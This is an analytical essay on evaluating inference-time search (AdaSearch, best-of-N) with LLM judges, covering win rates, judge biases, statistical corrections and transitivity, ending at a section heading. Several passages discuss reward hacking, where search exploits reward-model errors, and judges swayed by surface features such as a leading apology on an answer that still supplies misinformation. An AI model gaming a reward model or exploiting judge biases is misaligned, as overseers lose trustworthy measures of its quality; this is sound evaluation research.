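The AdaSearch comparison uses a separately trained judge, but the test prompts and part of the selector's training data both come from HH-RLHF. If the selector trained on those same prompts, it may choose better on them than on new ones, and the win rate would overstate how well the system works elsewhere.

The HarmfulQA results make this less of a worry. HarmfulQA isn't among the selector's listed training sources, yet best-of-30 beat the vanilla model on 75% to 83% of its prompts, compared with 62% to 77% on HH-RLHF. A gain evidently doesn't require familiar prompts. GPT-4.1 could also have been trained on HH-RLHF, which is public, and could have learned some of the same preferences from it.

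### Why best-of-30 fell short of 96.8%

On HH-RLHF, best-of-30 would have beaten the vanilla model in 96.8% of comparisons, ignoring ties, if GPT-4.1 had always agreed with the selector. Its actual win rates were 20 to 35 points lower. The AdaSearch paper's formal definition of the win rate uses the reward score, but its appendix names GPT-4.1 as the judge. The appendix is almost certainly right, because win rates should have been close to 97% if the selector had been the judge.

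The gap can also roughly indicate how well the selector and GPT-4.1 agree. If the selector's scores and GPT-4.1's assessments of quality follow bell curves, win rates of 62% to 77% correspond to correlations of about 0.2 to 0.5 among answers to the same prompt. But the same win rates would result if GPT-4.1 chose at random on between 43% and 75% of the prompts and agreed perfectly with the selector on the rest.

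So the gap shows that GPT-4.1's verdicts didn't always agree with the selector's scores, but not whether the selector was weak, the judge was inconsistent, or many answers were equally harmless. A win rate above 50% means that the search helped by GPT-4.1's standard, so the gap isn't evidence of overoptimization either. To detect overoptimization, evaluators would have to increase N and see whether the win rate eventually fell.

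The remaining wins may not reflect better answers. Suppose a selector measured only length, and the judge picked the longer answer 70% of the time regardless of quality. The longest of thirty answers would be longer than a new one 96.8% of the time, and best-of-30 would win about 69% of contests, which is in the middle of the range that Quamar and colleagues report. A win rate well below 96.8% is therefore compatible with a selector that does not improve quality.

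### Choosing among answers to one prompt

Scoring models can look reliable overall and still be poor at picking the best of several answers to one prompt, which is what search requires. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated with reference scores at 0.47 across the whole dataset, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt.

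The overall correlation was higher because some prompts tend to get worse answers than others. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% in the reference scores. Knowing that one prompt is harder than another raises the overall correlation but doesn't help choose among answers to the same prompt.

Always choosing the best of the four answers would improve on a random choice, but picking the one GPT-5 scored highest achieved only 21% of that improvement. It found the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. In a separate test with two answers per prompt, comparing the answers directly, which produces far fewer ties, raised the share of the possible improvement from 21% to 61%. A set of very easy pairs inflated both figures in that test.

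AdaSearch's selector is a reward model, which should have less trouble with ties because it gives finer scores and was trained on comparisons between answers to the same prompt. But differences between prompts may inflate the 0.51 correlation between its scores after the first block and its final scores. If Quamar and colleagues pooled their 50 prompts, part of that correlation could come from prompts on which every answer scores badly. The early scores would then be less reliable for choosing among possible openings to the same answer.

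### Does a win with GPT-4 rule out reward hacking?

Wang and colleagues use an independent judge, GPT-4, to argue that their gains did not come from reward hacking. Their method reshapes the reward before it guides the search, giving a large boost to answers that score above a threshold that varies by prompt. GPT-4 compared the method's answers with those from three other ways of handling the reward, using 300 prompts per comparison. On average, the new method won or tied about 67% to 70% of the time.

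GPT-4 can catch some reward hacking. When Wang and colleagues made an existing method follow the reward more strongly, the average reward kept rising, but GPT-4 rated the method's win-or-tie rate against the model without alignment below 40%. Capping the reward for each token lowered the scores and improved GPT-4's verdicts. This pattern is strong evidence that the search is exploiting errors in the reward model.

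The reverse inference is weaker, and counting ties as wins weakens it further. A system that wins or ties 67% of the time loses 33%, so if more than about a third of the contests were ties, it lost more often than it won. Ties are likely here because GPT-4 scored both answers from 1 to 10 and the higher score won.

Even a clear majority of outright wins wouldn't rule out reward hacking if the judge and the reward model shared a bias. The judge, GPT-4, had instructions to consider "depth" and "level of detail", which could favor longer answers. If the reward model also favors length, both the reward and the win rate will rise when the search picks longer answers, whether or not they are more useful.

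The TPO results on AlpacaEval 2 show how much length can matter. With the Tülu selector, the 70B SFT model's raw win rate rose by 22.7 points, but its length-controlled win rate rose by only 5.4.

Length probably matters less in the AdaSearch comparison on harmlessness, because the small models' answers stop at 128 tokens and the instructions to GPT-4.1 don't mention detail. The reward model and the judge more plausibly share a preference for reassuring or cautious wording. In one example from Wang and colleagues, a user asks how to overdose on medication. The answer guided by the original reward treats the question as a possible emergency and urges the user to seek help. The answer guided by the reshaped reward refuses explicitly and gives similar advice, then fills the remaining space with repeated offers of help. A reward model and a judge that both favor explicit refusals and supportive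 language might prefer the second answer despite the repetition.

Grading with other reward models can expose some of these shared biases. Wang and colleagues guided one search with Skywork-Llama and graded the answers with Skywork-Qwen. Reshaping the reward raised the average grade from 3.20 to 3.40. When Skywork-Qwen guided the search and UltraRM graded the answers, reshaping raised it from −4.58 to −4.52. Different reward models use different scales, so the sizes of these gains aren't directly comparable.

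A more informative check of AdaSearch would have people compare the answers whose selector scores rose most during the search with ordinary answers of similar length. If the search was exploiting the selector's errors, those errors should be easiest to find in the answers whose scores rose most.

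## How far do an automatic judge's errors distort the result?

Automatic judges make mistakes even when no search was used to produce the answers. How much these mistakes matter depends on whether they favor one side. If GPT-4.1 misjudges wins by the small system as often as wins by Llama 405B, its mistakes pull the win rate toward 50%, so a result of 74% understates the small system's lead. If its mistakes mostly favor the small system, they can turn a true loss into a reported win.

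### Position

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of automatic judges. In one test, three models compared pairs of very similar answers twice, with the order swapped the second time. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases. Claude-v1 did so in only 24%, and in 75% it chose whichever answer came first.

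Later models have the same problem. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges choose between summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian. Swapping the two summaries reversed the verdict on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. In most settings, the judge favored the summary printed next to the article. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found reversals in 55% of pairs across four open-weight judges. Choosing at random would produce reversals in only half of pairs, so a higher rate means that the order influenced the verdicts. The bias varies widely between models. On one set of summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) counted 908 order-dependent results for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 142 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

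AdaSearch's evaluators shuffled the answers, so neither system benefits from position on average. But a verdict decided by position carries no information about the answers. If position decided 24% of the verdicts, Mistral-7B's overall win rate of 73.77% would mean that it won 81% of the rest. With shuffled answers, position bias pulls a winner's measured win rate toward 50%, so it can't explain why all eight small systems won more than 70% of the time.

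Zheng and colleagues used a stricter method, judging every pair in both orders and counting a reversal as a tie. This shows how many verdicts depend on position. With three independent shuffles, about three quarters of the prompts would be judged in both orders, so Quamar and colleagues could have counted reversals too, but they report only averages. But counting reversals as ties discards any real preference the judge had on those pairs, as Awuni and colleagues point out.

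### Tone, length and format

Shuffling can't correct for features of the answer itself, such as its length. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing lists and padded each with a rephrased copy of its own list. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. AlpacaEval introduced a length-controlled win rate in 2024 to correct for this bias.

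In Zarei and colleagues' experiment, the longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons at first and 57% once all summaries had to keep to a fixed share of the article's length. Part of the original advantage may have been deserved, since a longer summary can cover more. Stronger judges may not have this bias. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested fifteen judges and found a strong preference for length in the cheap ones and none in the most capable.

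In judgments of harmlessness, tone seems to matter more than length. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 judges on 2,303 pairs of answers to safety prompts, with changes that should not affect safety, such as adding an apology to the start of an answer. In one example, the answer begins "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this", then supplies the requested tweets claiming that chemtrails are real.

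They measured the effect in two ways. One test compared each altered answer with its own original, where the right verdict is a tie. The other altered all of one model's answers and measured how far its win rate against a different model moved. These are the results for GPT-4o, in percentage points:

| Change to the answer | Wins minus losses against its own original | Shift in win rate against another model |
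|---|---|---|
| Apology added at the start | +83 | +13 |
| Invented source added | −4 | −7 |
| Same content in more words | −14 | −1 |
| Offer of further help added at the end | 0 | 0 |
| Answer shown first instead of second | 0 | −15 |

Shuffling deals only with the last row of the table. The apology moved win rates by more than two points for nine of the eleven judges, though Command R penalized it.

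An effect of 13 points would not bring any of the eight AdaSearch win rates down to 50%. It is also close to a worst case, since an apology was added to every answer from one model. But the bias is hard to detect in an ordinary contest, because real refusals often include an apology and are usually safer. A judge that only looked for apologies would therefore often agree with people. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* makes the general point that comparisons alone can't separate an answer's quality from the judge's bias toward certain kinds of presentation. Separating them requires outside evidence, such as human labels, or an assumption about one of the two.

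### Familiar text

Zheng and colleagues also suspected that judges favor their own answers, but had too little data to be sure. Such a bias is hard to measure because a judge's own answers may actually be better.

Awuni and colleagues avoided this problem by having different judges evaluate the same answers. They used four model families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi), with a larger model from each family as the judge and a smaller one writing answers, so no judge evaluated its own answers. An answer received 6.7 points more support from the judge in its own family than from the other three judges. The difference ranged from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. A cruder comparison had made Qwen look heavily biased and Yi almost unbiased, mainly because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst.

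Of the twenty models tested as judges in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), eight favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers, and three were close to neutral.

None of the models in the AdaSearch contest comes from OpenAI, so GPT-4.1 was not judging its own family. It might still have favored familiar text, meaning text to which it assigned a high probability. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, judges assigned about twice as much probability to each token of an answer from their own family as to a token from another family. Accounting for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, although that doesn't prove that familiarity caused the effect. *Play Favorites* (2025) cites earlier work in which judges gave higher scores to more predictable text, as measured by perplexity.

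If GPT-4.1 favors predictable text, AdaSearch has an advantage that best-of-30 mostly lacks. AdaSearch made DeepSeek 7B's answers on HarmfulQA far more predictable, while best-of-30 lowered their perplexity only from 37.8 to 34.8. This might help explain why AdaSearch did so much better against Llama 405B. But Quamar and colleagues measured perplexity with Google's Gemma 2, and different text may be predictable to GPT-4.1. A preference for predictable text also can't easily explain why AdaSearch and best-of-30 did about equally well against DeepSeek's ordinary answers on HH-RLHF, with win rates of 77% and 76%.

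### The wording of the instruction

A judge's verdict can also depend on how evaluators word the instruction. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, gave 25 judges the same items under two instructions with the same meaning, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" They also repeated one instruction unchanged to see how often a judge's verdict changed anyway. Rewording reduced agreement by a further 18 points when judges rated a summary's coherence from one to five, but by only 4.5 points when they chose the better of two answers.

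Yagubyan found a larger effect. Rewording the instruction reversed the judge's majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases across ten questions and two judges. The sample is tiny, and the paired answers were similar in quality, whereas Bellibatlu and colleagues used only pairs on which human voters had a clear favorite. Wording probably matters most when the answers are close in quality.

If a new wording changed 4.5% of GPT-4.1's verdicts, it could move the win rate by at most 4.5 points, and only if every change favored the same system. The format of the AdaSearch instruction may matter more. GPT-4.1 has to name the winner before giving its reasons, so the reasons can't inform the choice. Zarei and colleagues had judges reflect on each criterion separately and let them call the summaries equal. Together, these changes reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%. That made the judges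 more consistent, though not necessarily more accurate.

### Agreement with people

Despite these problems, evaluators have good reasons to use automatic judges. They cost orders of magnitude less than human annotators, so evaluators can afford many more comparisons. Their verdicts are also fairly repeatable. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant ran the same comparisons again, GPT-4o changed 3.1% of its verdicts, and the win rates moved by less than a point.

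Judges also tend to agree with people when one answer is clearly better. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's agreement with people rose from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. Overall, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of comparisons, leaving out ties, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%. When experts who had disagreed with GPT-4 were shown its reasoning, they called its verdict reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own in 34%.

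Rankings of whole systems follow the same pattern. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) ranked 18 models with automatic judges and compared the results with Chatbot Arena's human votes. The best combinations of judge and prompts gave rank correlations above 0.9, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was much worse for models about 40 rating points apart, a gap that on the usual scale means people prefer the better model about 56% of the time. A true win rate of 74% would be well outside that difficult range.

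These results mostly concern general quality, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they largely neglected safety. In Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's study, the 11 judges agreed with trained safety annotators on only 62% to 71% of pairs, with GPT-4o at 68%. For answers about self-harm, no judge reached 60%. Part of the disagreement may come from the instructions, which encouraged annotators to choose the higher-quality answer when both were equally safe but required the judges to call such pairs a tie.

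Judges do better when they assess one answer at a time. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), two AI judges and three people rated 80 samples for harm. The judges and the people agreed on whether a final answer was unsafe with a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The judges agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other. Recognizing an unsafe answer is probably easier than deciding which of two acceptable answers is safer, as GPT-4.1 had to do in the AdaSearch evaluation.

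A panel of judges helps somewhat. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant combined three models, two of which had opposite position biases. The panel was less sensitive to irrelevant features than most single judges, but apologies in the answers and the answers' position still affected its judgments.

### Correcting the win rate

If evaluators know how often a judge is wrong in each direction, they can correct the win rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a method from 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. It uses two rates:

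- $q_1$ is how often the judge picks the tested system when people prefer its answer.
- $q_0$ is how often the judge picks the baseline when people prefer the baseline's answer.

If the tested system's true win rate is $\theta$, the judge will report a win rate of

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

The first term counts the wins that the judge recognizes, and the second counts the losses that it mistakes for wins. Solving for the true win rate gives

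$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Suppose $q_1$ is 0.80 and $q_0$ is 0.70, and the judge reports win rates of 74% with search and 45% without it, roughly the figures for Mistral-7B. The corrected rates are

$$\frac{0.74 + 0.70 - 1}{0.80 + 0.70 - 1} = 88\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.45 + 0.70 - 1}{0.80 + 0.70 - 1} = 30\%$$

The reported difference of 29 points becomes 58. With this judge, search would have helped twice as much as the raw figures suggest.

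A different judge could reverse the conclusion. If $q_1$ were 0.95 and $q_0$ only 0.40, the judge would label nearly all of the small system's wins correctly but count most of its losses as wins. A reported 74% would then correspond to a true win rate of 40%.

Nobody has published these two rates for GPT-4.1 in the AdaSearch contest, but the formula limits what they could be. A judge that is right 68% of the time, whichever side should win, can't give a win rate above 68%, even to a system that should win every contest. All eight AdaSearch win rates are higher than that. So either GPT-4.1 was more accurate on these pairs than GPT-4o was in Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's study, or its errors favored the small systems. The comparison is rough because that study allowed ties, but it shows why a single agreement figure isn't enough.

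The correction also makes the result less certain. Suppose people label 200 pairs to estimate the two rates in the first example, 100 that the small system truly won and 100 that it truly lost. On 300 test prompts, the reported 74% has a margin of error of about 5 points. Dividing by $q_0 + q_1 - 1$, which is 0.5 here, doubles the margin to 10 points. Uncertainty about the two rates widens it to about 17, so the true win rate could be from 71% to 100%. Lee and colleagues show that dividing the labels unevenly narrows the margin. For a win rate this high, their rule would put about 140 of the 200 labels on true wins, which lowers the margin to just under 16 points.

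They tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, treating human votes as the truth and using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. For each of six models, they used a tenth of the labeled pairs to estimate the judge's error rates and the rest to test the corrected win rate, and repeated this with 100 random splits. The uncorrected win rates were biased for all six models, and the correction brought the average bias close to zero. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

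If human labels are available, it may be better to use them without the judge. If people labeled 200 randomly chosen pairs from the contest and the small system won 88% of them, the margin of error would be 4.5 points. Lee and colleagues calculate when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than the same labels alone, assuming that the judge's verdicts are free and unlimited. A judge that is equally accurate whichever answer people prefer has to be right more than about 85% of the time, even in the most favorable case. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, where the comparisons were easier.

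### Calibrating on ordinary answers

Unlike several other corrections, this one allows the share of wins to differ between the labeled pairs and the test pairs. But it assumes that the judge's two accuracy rates are the same for both sets, and search could make them differ.

Suppose evaluators calibrate GPT-4.1 on ordinary answers and find, as in the first example, that it correctly labels 80% of the small system's wins and 70% of its losses. Search then produces more answers with a reassuring tone or predictable phrasing, which GPT-4.1 overrates, so it now correctly labels 90% of the wins but only 45% of the losses. A reported win rate of 74% would then mean a true win rate of 54%. Correcting it with the rates from ordinary answers would give 88%, which is further from the true rate than the uncorrected 74%.

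A judge's error rate can also depend on the type of harm. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that GPT-4o agreed with people on 73% of pairs about child sexual abuse material but only 56% of pairs about self-harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) also found that disagreement between judges varies with the criterion and the harm category. Error rates measured on one mix of prompts may therefore be wrong for another.

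The safest approach is to have people label a random sample of pairs from the contest itself, with separate samples for searched and ordinary answers. Evaluators would also have to decide how to count pairs where people see no difference, because the formula assumes that every pair has a true winner, and two equally harmless answers don't have one.

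## Does a win over one baseline carry over to other opponents?

Mistral-7B with AdaSearch won 73.77% of its comparisons with Llama 405B. Suppose Llama 405B wins 60% of its comparisons with some third model. It doesn't follow that the small system would beat the third model, let alone by a wider margin. That would require the results to be transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. Rock-paper-scissors isn't transitive, because rock beats scissors and scissors beat paper, but rock loses to paper.

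Applied to whole systems instead of single answers, the Bradley-Terry model turns this assumption into an exact prediction. The prediction is easiest to calculate with odds, meaning the number of wins per loss, so a win rate of 75% corresponds to odds of 3. Differences in strength add up along a chain of opponents, so the odds multiply:

$$\text{odds}(A \text{ beats } C) = \text{odds}(A \text{ beats } B) \times \text{odds}(B \text{ beats } C)$$

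In the example, the odds are 2.81 and 1.5. Their product is 4.22, which is a win rate of 81% against the third model.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) uses a looser condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two win rates, which is 73.77% in the example. This condition holds for every model that gives each competitor a single score and adds the same kind of independent noise to all of them, whatever formula it uses to turn scores into win rates.

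### Checking AdaSearch's figures against each other

Quamar and colleagues published enough win rates to test both conditions. Mistral-7B's best-of-30 answers beat its ordinary answers 76.67% of the time (odds of 3.29), and its ordinary answers beat Llama 405B's 43.82% of the time (odds of 0.78). Multiplying the odds gives 2.56, so Bradley-Terry predicts that the best-of-30 answers should beat Llama 405B's about 72% of the time. The reported figure is 41.95%. For AdaSearch, the same calculation gives 76%, and the reported figure is 73.77%.

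These are the predictions for all eight small models against Llama 405B, in percent:

| Small model | Best-of-30, predicted | Best-of-30, reported | AdaSearch, predicted | AdaSearch, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B DPO | 80 | 67 | 87 | 85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B SFT | 80 | 57 | 86 | 84 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 65 | 46 | 74 | 76 |
| Mistral-7B | 72 | 42 | 76 | 74 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 77 | 61 | 78 | 73 |
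| Llama 3.1 8B | 61 | 43 | 72 | 71 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 63 | 62 | 70 | 71 |
| Llama 2 7B | 66 | 51 | 70 | 71 |

The AdaSearch predictions are all within five points of the reported figures. The best-of-30 predictions are 13 to 30 points too high for every model except Pythia. Sampling error can't explain a gap as large as Mistral-7B's. Allowing for sampling error, the prediction is between about 64% and 78%, and the reported figure is between 36% and 48%.

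A different formula for converting strengths into win rates wouldn't solve the problem, because the best-of-30 figures for six of the eight models also violate strong stochastic transitivity, five of them by more than ten points. Llama 405B beat Mistral-7B's best-of-30 answers 58% of the time, and those answers beat Mistral-7B's ordinary answers 77% of the time. Under strong stochastic transitivity, Llama 405B should therefore have beaten the ordinary answers at least 77% of the time, but it did so only 56% of the time. For each small model, though, the ordinary answers, the best-of-30 answers and Llama 405B can still be ranked so that each beats everything below it.

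For Mistral-7B, the results against ordinary answers imply that AdaSearch would beat best-of-30 in about 55% of direct comparisons, while the results against Llama 405B imply about 80%. Quamar and colleagues don't report the direct comparison, the only one missing among these four systems. Running it once would have taken 300 more verdicts.

### Possible explanations

Quamar and colleagues don't state whether the ordinary answers compared with Llama 405B's were the same ones compared with the best-of-30 answers, or whether both sets of comparisons used the same 300 prompts. New answers to the same prompts should make little difference on average, but a different mix of prompts could make more.

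The pattern could also arise from differences between prompts, even if GPT-4.1 never contradicted itself. The following rankings of the answers to 100 prompts reproduce Mistral-7B's figures to the nearest percentage point:

| Number of prompts | Best answer | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | Llama 405B | Best-of-30 | Ordinary |
| 33 | Best-of-30 | Ordinary | Llama 405B |
| 12 | Llama 405B | Ordinary | Best-of-30 |
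| 9 | Ordinary | Best-of-30 | Llama 405B |
| 2 | Ordinary | Llama 405B | Best-of-30 |

Here best-of-30 beats the ordinary answer on 77 prompts but beats Llama 405B on only 42. Llama 405B's answer is nearly always better than both small-model answers or worse than both, so choosing the better of the two almost never changes the result against it. AdaSearch could still beat Llama 405B on 74 prompts if it improved enough to win on about 32 of the 44 prompts in the top row. Best-of-30 already beats the ordinary answer on those prompts, so this improvement would not raise AdaSearch's win rate over ordinary answers.

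GPT-4.1's preferences may also have been circular, with the best-of-30 answer beating the ordinary one, the ordinary one beating Llama 405B's, and Llama 405B's beating the best-of-30 answer. Finally, there may be a simple mistake, such as the wrong set of answers in one of the comparisons.

The published averages aren't enough to tell which of these happened, and more than one may have. They do offer one clue, because both predictions for each model rely on the same figure for ordinary answers against Llama 405B. If that figure were badly wrong, the AdaSearch predictions should be wrong too, unless a second error cancelled the first. The individual verdicts would mostly settle the question, because they would show whether the prompts matched and how often GPT-4.1's choices formed a cycle on a single prompt.

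### How often judges contradict themselves

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether LLM judges contradict themselves when comparing models on the AlpacaEval prompts. For each prompt, they gave a judge three models' answers, one pair at a time and in both orders, and checked whether the three verdicts were consistent with a single ranking. Across four sets of three models, GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts were inconsistent, or non-transitive, on 4% to 8% of prompts, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's on 21% to 23%.

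Most of these cases involved near-ties. If the judge sees no difference between A and B or between B and C but prefers A to C, its verdicts count as non-transitive, although small differences may have added up. When Xu and colleagues counted every preference as a win or a loss, however slight, the rate of non-transitive verdicts fell below 3% for both judges. AdaSearch's judge had to pick a winner every time, so this lower figure is the closer comparison.

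Contradictions were most common when the three models were of similar quality, at least with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Position bias added to them. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge, swapping the order of the answers changed at least one of its three preferences on over 96% of prompts. Asking GPT-4 Turbo to reason before choosing made it less sensitive to order, but raised the number of non-transitive cases for the most closely matched models from 68 to 153 of the 805 prompts.

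When Xu and colleagues averaged over all the prompts, the contradictions mostly disappeared. Among 20 models, they found no case of A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Such a cycle did appear when they used a single verdict per pair with the answers in random order. Qwen1.5-72B then beat Yi-34B, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5-72B.

Smaller deviations remained even with the careful procedure. GPT-4 Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. Bradley-Terry therefore predicts that GPT-4 Turbo will also beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but the observed rate was 72%. That gap is four points, compared with 30 for Mistral-7B. Inconsistent judging could explain the whole Mistral-7B gap only if GPT-4.1 was far less consistent when judging harmlessness than GPT-4 Turbo was when judging general quality.

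Chawla and colleagues suggest one way that could happen. They asked seven open models to choose between pairs of items in four tasks. In one task, the models had to decide which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice. GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly preferred the old woman to the athlete. In nearly every combination of model and task, random noise around a single ranking couldn't explain the contradictions, and controlling for the order and wording of the questions didn't remove them.

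To explain this, Chawla and colleagues propose that a model switches between several rankings, each consistent in itself. Voting theorists have long known that such a mixture can produce cycles. Suppose one voter ranks three candidates A-B-C, another B-C-A and a third C-A-B. Two of the three voters then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. When Chawla and colleagues fitted mixtures of rankings to the models' choices, the effective number of rankings ranged from one to almost five. For Google's Gemma 4 31B, it was one on the car dilemmas but about three when the model decided which joke was funnier.

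A judge of harmlessness could plausibly do something similar, sometimes putting more weight on dangerous instructions and sometimes on a rude tone. No published test shows whether GPT-4.1 does. Averaging over prompts can also produce a cycle between systems, even with a perfectly consistent judge, because each prompt counts as a vote.

### Tournaments instead of a single baseline

Changing the baseline can change a ranking even without cycles. Xu and colleagues used each of their 20 models as the baseline in turn, producing 20 rankings. Only 20% of the models held the same place in all of them, and on average two rankings agreed on 61% of places. These figures somewhat overstate the instability, because when two adjacent models swap places, both count as changed.

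Their remedy is a round-robin tournament, in which every model meets every other and a Bradley-Terry model turns all the results into one score per model. The scores then depend on 19 opponents instead of one. To see whether this helped, Xu and colleagues compared the rankings with human votes from Chatbot Arena:

| Ranking method | Spearman correlation with human ranking | Kendall correlation with human ranking |
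|---|---|---|
| One baseline | 81.4% | 63.2% |
| Round-robin | 85.4% | 68.4% |
| One baseline, length-controlled | 95.0% | 82.1% |
| Round-robin, length-controlled | 96.4% | 86.3% |

The round-robin improved agreement on both measures, but correcting for the judge's bias toward long answers improved it much more. An evaluator who can do only one should correct for length, at least on AlpacaEval.

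A round-robin requires many matches because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of models. Twenty models form 190 pairs, while comparing them with a single baseline takes only 19. Xu and colleagues therefore propose a version with fewer matches, based on the Swiss system in chess, where players mostly meet opponents with similar scores. A new model first faces a random opponent. After each match, the organizers update its estimated strength and pair it with the closest-rated model it hasn't yet met. Adding a model to a list of 20 takes five matches instead of 20, and the rankings agreed with human votes almost as well as those from the full tournament.

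Contradictions remain in the results of a tournament, where they show up as cycles such as A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. Huang, Sun and Yang (2026) point out in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* that fitting one score per model to results full of cycles imposes an order the results don't have, which can distort the ranking. They reword each prompt several times, count the cycles among the models for each version, and discard the versions with too many. But close contests tend to produce the most cycles, so the remaining prompts may make the models look more clearly separated than they are.

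Huang and colleagues also describe the Davidson model, which extends Bradley-Terry with a parameter for ties. Under this model, two equally strong systems might each win a third of the time and tie the rest. Using it requires a judge that can declare ties, and AdaSearch's judge couldn't.

### Which baseline to choose

Many evaluators will keep using a single baseline because it requires fewer comparisons. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tested which models make good baselines. They had 22 models answer the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard 2.0 and five judges compare every pair of answers to each prompt, for a total of 866,250 comparisons. For each judge, they derived a reference ranking from all the pairs and checked how closely they could recover it using only the comparisons with one baseline.

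Models in the middle of the ranking made the best baselines, and those at either end made the worst. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, using Gemma 3 27B as the baseline put 5 of the 231 pairs of models in the wrong order, compared with 20 for Llama 4 Maverick, a weak model in this group, and 21 for OpenAI's o3, the strongest. All five judges gave the least accurate ranking when o3 was the baseline. Yet evaluators often choose a strong model as the baseline, assuming it sets a high standard.

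A very strong baseline is a poor choice because it beats almost every other model. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3's answer beat those of all the other models, so using o3 as the baseline on these prompts gave no information about how the others compared. Don-Yehiya and colleagues measure a baseline's "informativeness" as the share of cases in which two models get different verdicts against it on the same prompt. It ranged from 45% for o3 to 61% for o3 Mini. Ten prompts were enough to identify the least informative baselines, so an evaluator can test a candidate on a few prompts before running the full comparison.

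Low informativeness raises the number of prompts needed to show that one system is better than another. The following figures are for a one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference:

| Better system's share of informative prompts | Informative prompts needed | Total prompts, best baseline (61% informative) | Total prompts, o3 (45% informative) |
|---|---|---|---|
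| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65% | 67 | 110 | 149 |
| 70% | 37 | 61 | 83 |
| 75% | 23 | 38 | 52 |

Detecting a 55% split would take more prompts than Arena-Hard 2.0 contains, even with the best baseline. AdaSearch's 300 prompts would be enough to detect a 60% split with the best baseline, but not with o3. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' judges could also distinguish slight wins from clear ones, which made more prompts informative. Some of that information is lost when a judge declares only wins and losses, as GPT-4.1 did.

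By this standard, Llama 405B was a reasonable baseline for the small models' ordinary answers, which won about half of their contests with it. It's less suitable for ranking the AdaSearch systems, which beat it most of the time. The two Tülu systems lost only 15.7% and 15.2% of their contests. Even if they never lost on the same prompt, their verdicts would differ on only about 93 of the 300 prompts (31%), too few to detect a 60% split between them.

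Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 405B Instruct as a baseline, using 11 models and the AlpacaEval prompts. Comparisons against it put 5 of the 55 pairs of models in the wrong order, while the two best baselines each reversed one pair and the worst, Falcon 40B, reversed 11. A baseline's usefulness depends on which models it has to separate, so this result doesn't show that Llama 3.1 405B Instruct would be a mediocre baseline for other sets of models.

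The choice of baseline mattered about as much as the choice of judge. When each judge compared every pair, the correlation between its ranking and human votes ranged from 0.333 for the worst judge to 0.514 for the best. For a given judge, switching from the worst baseline to the best raised the correlation by between 0.181 and 0.305.

The same results also show that a single baseline can work well. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the average baseline gave a correlation with human votes of 0.480, only slightly below the 0.495 from comparing every pair, and some baselines did better than that. The main risk is picking an unusually strong or weak baseline.

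### Contradictions between close competitors

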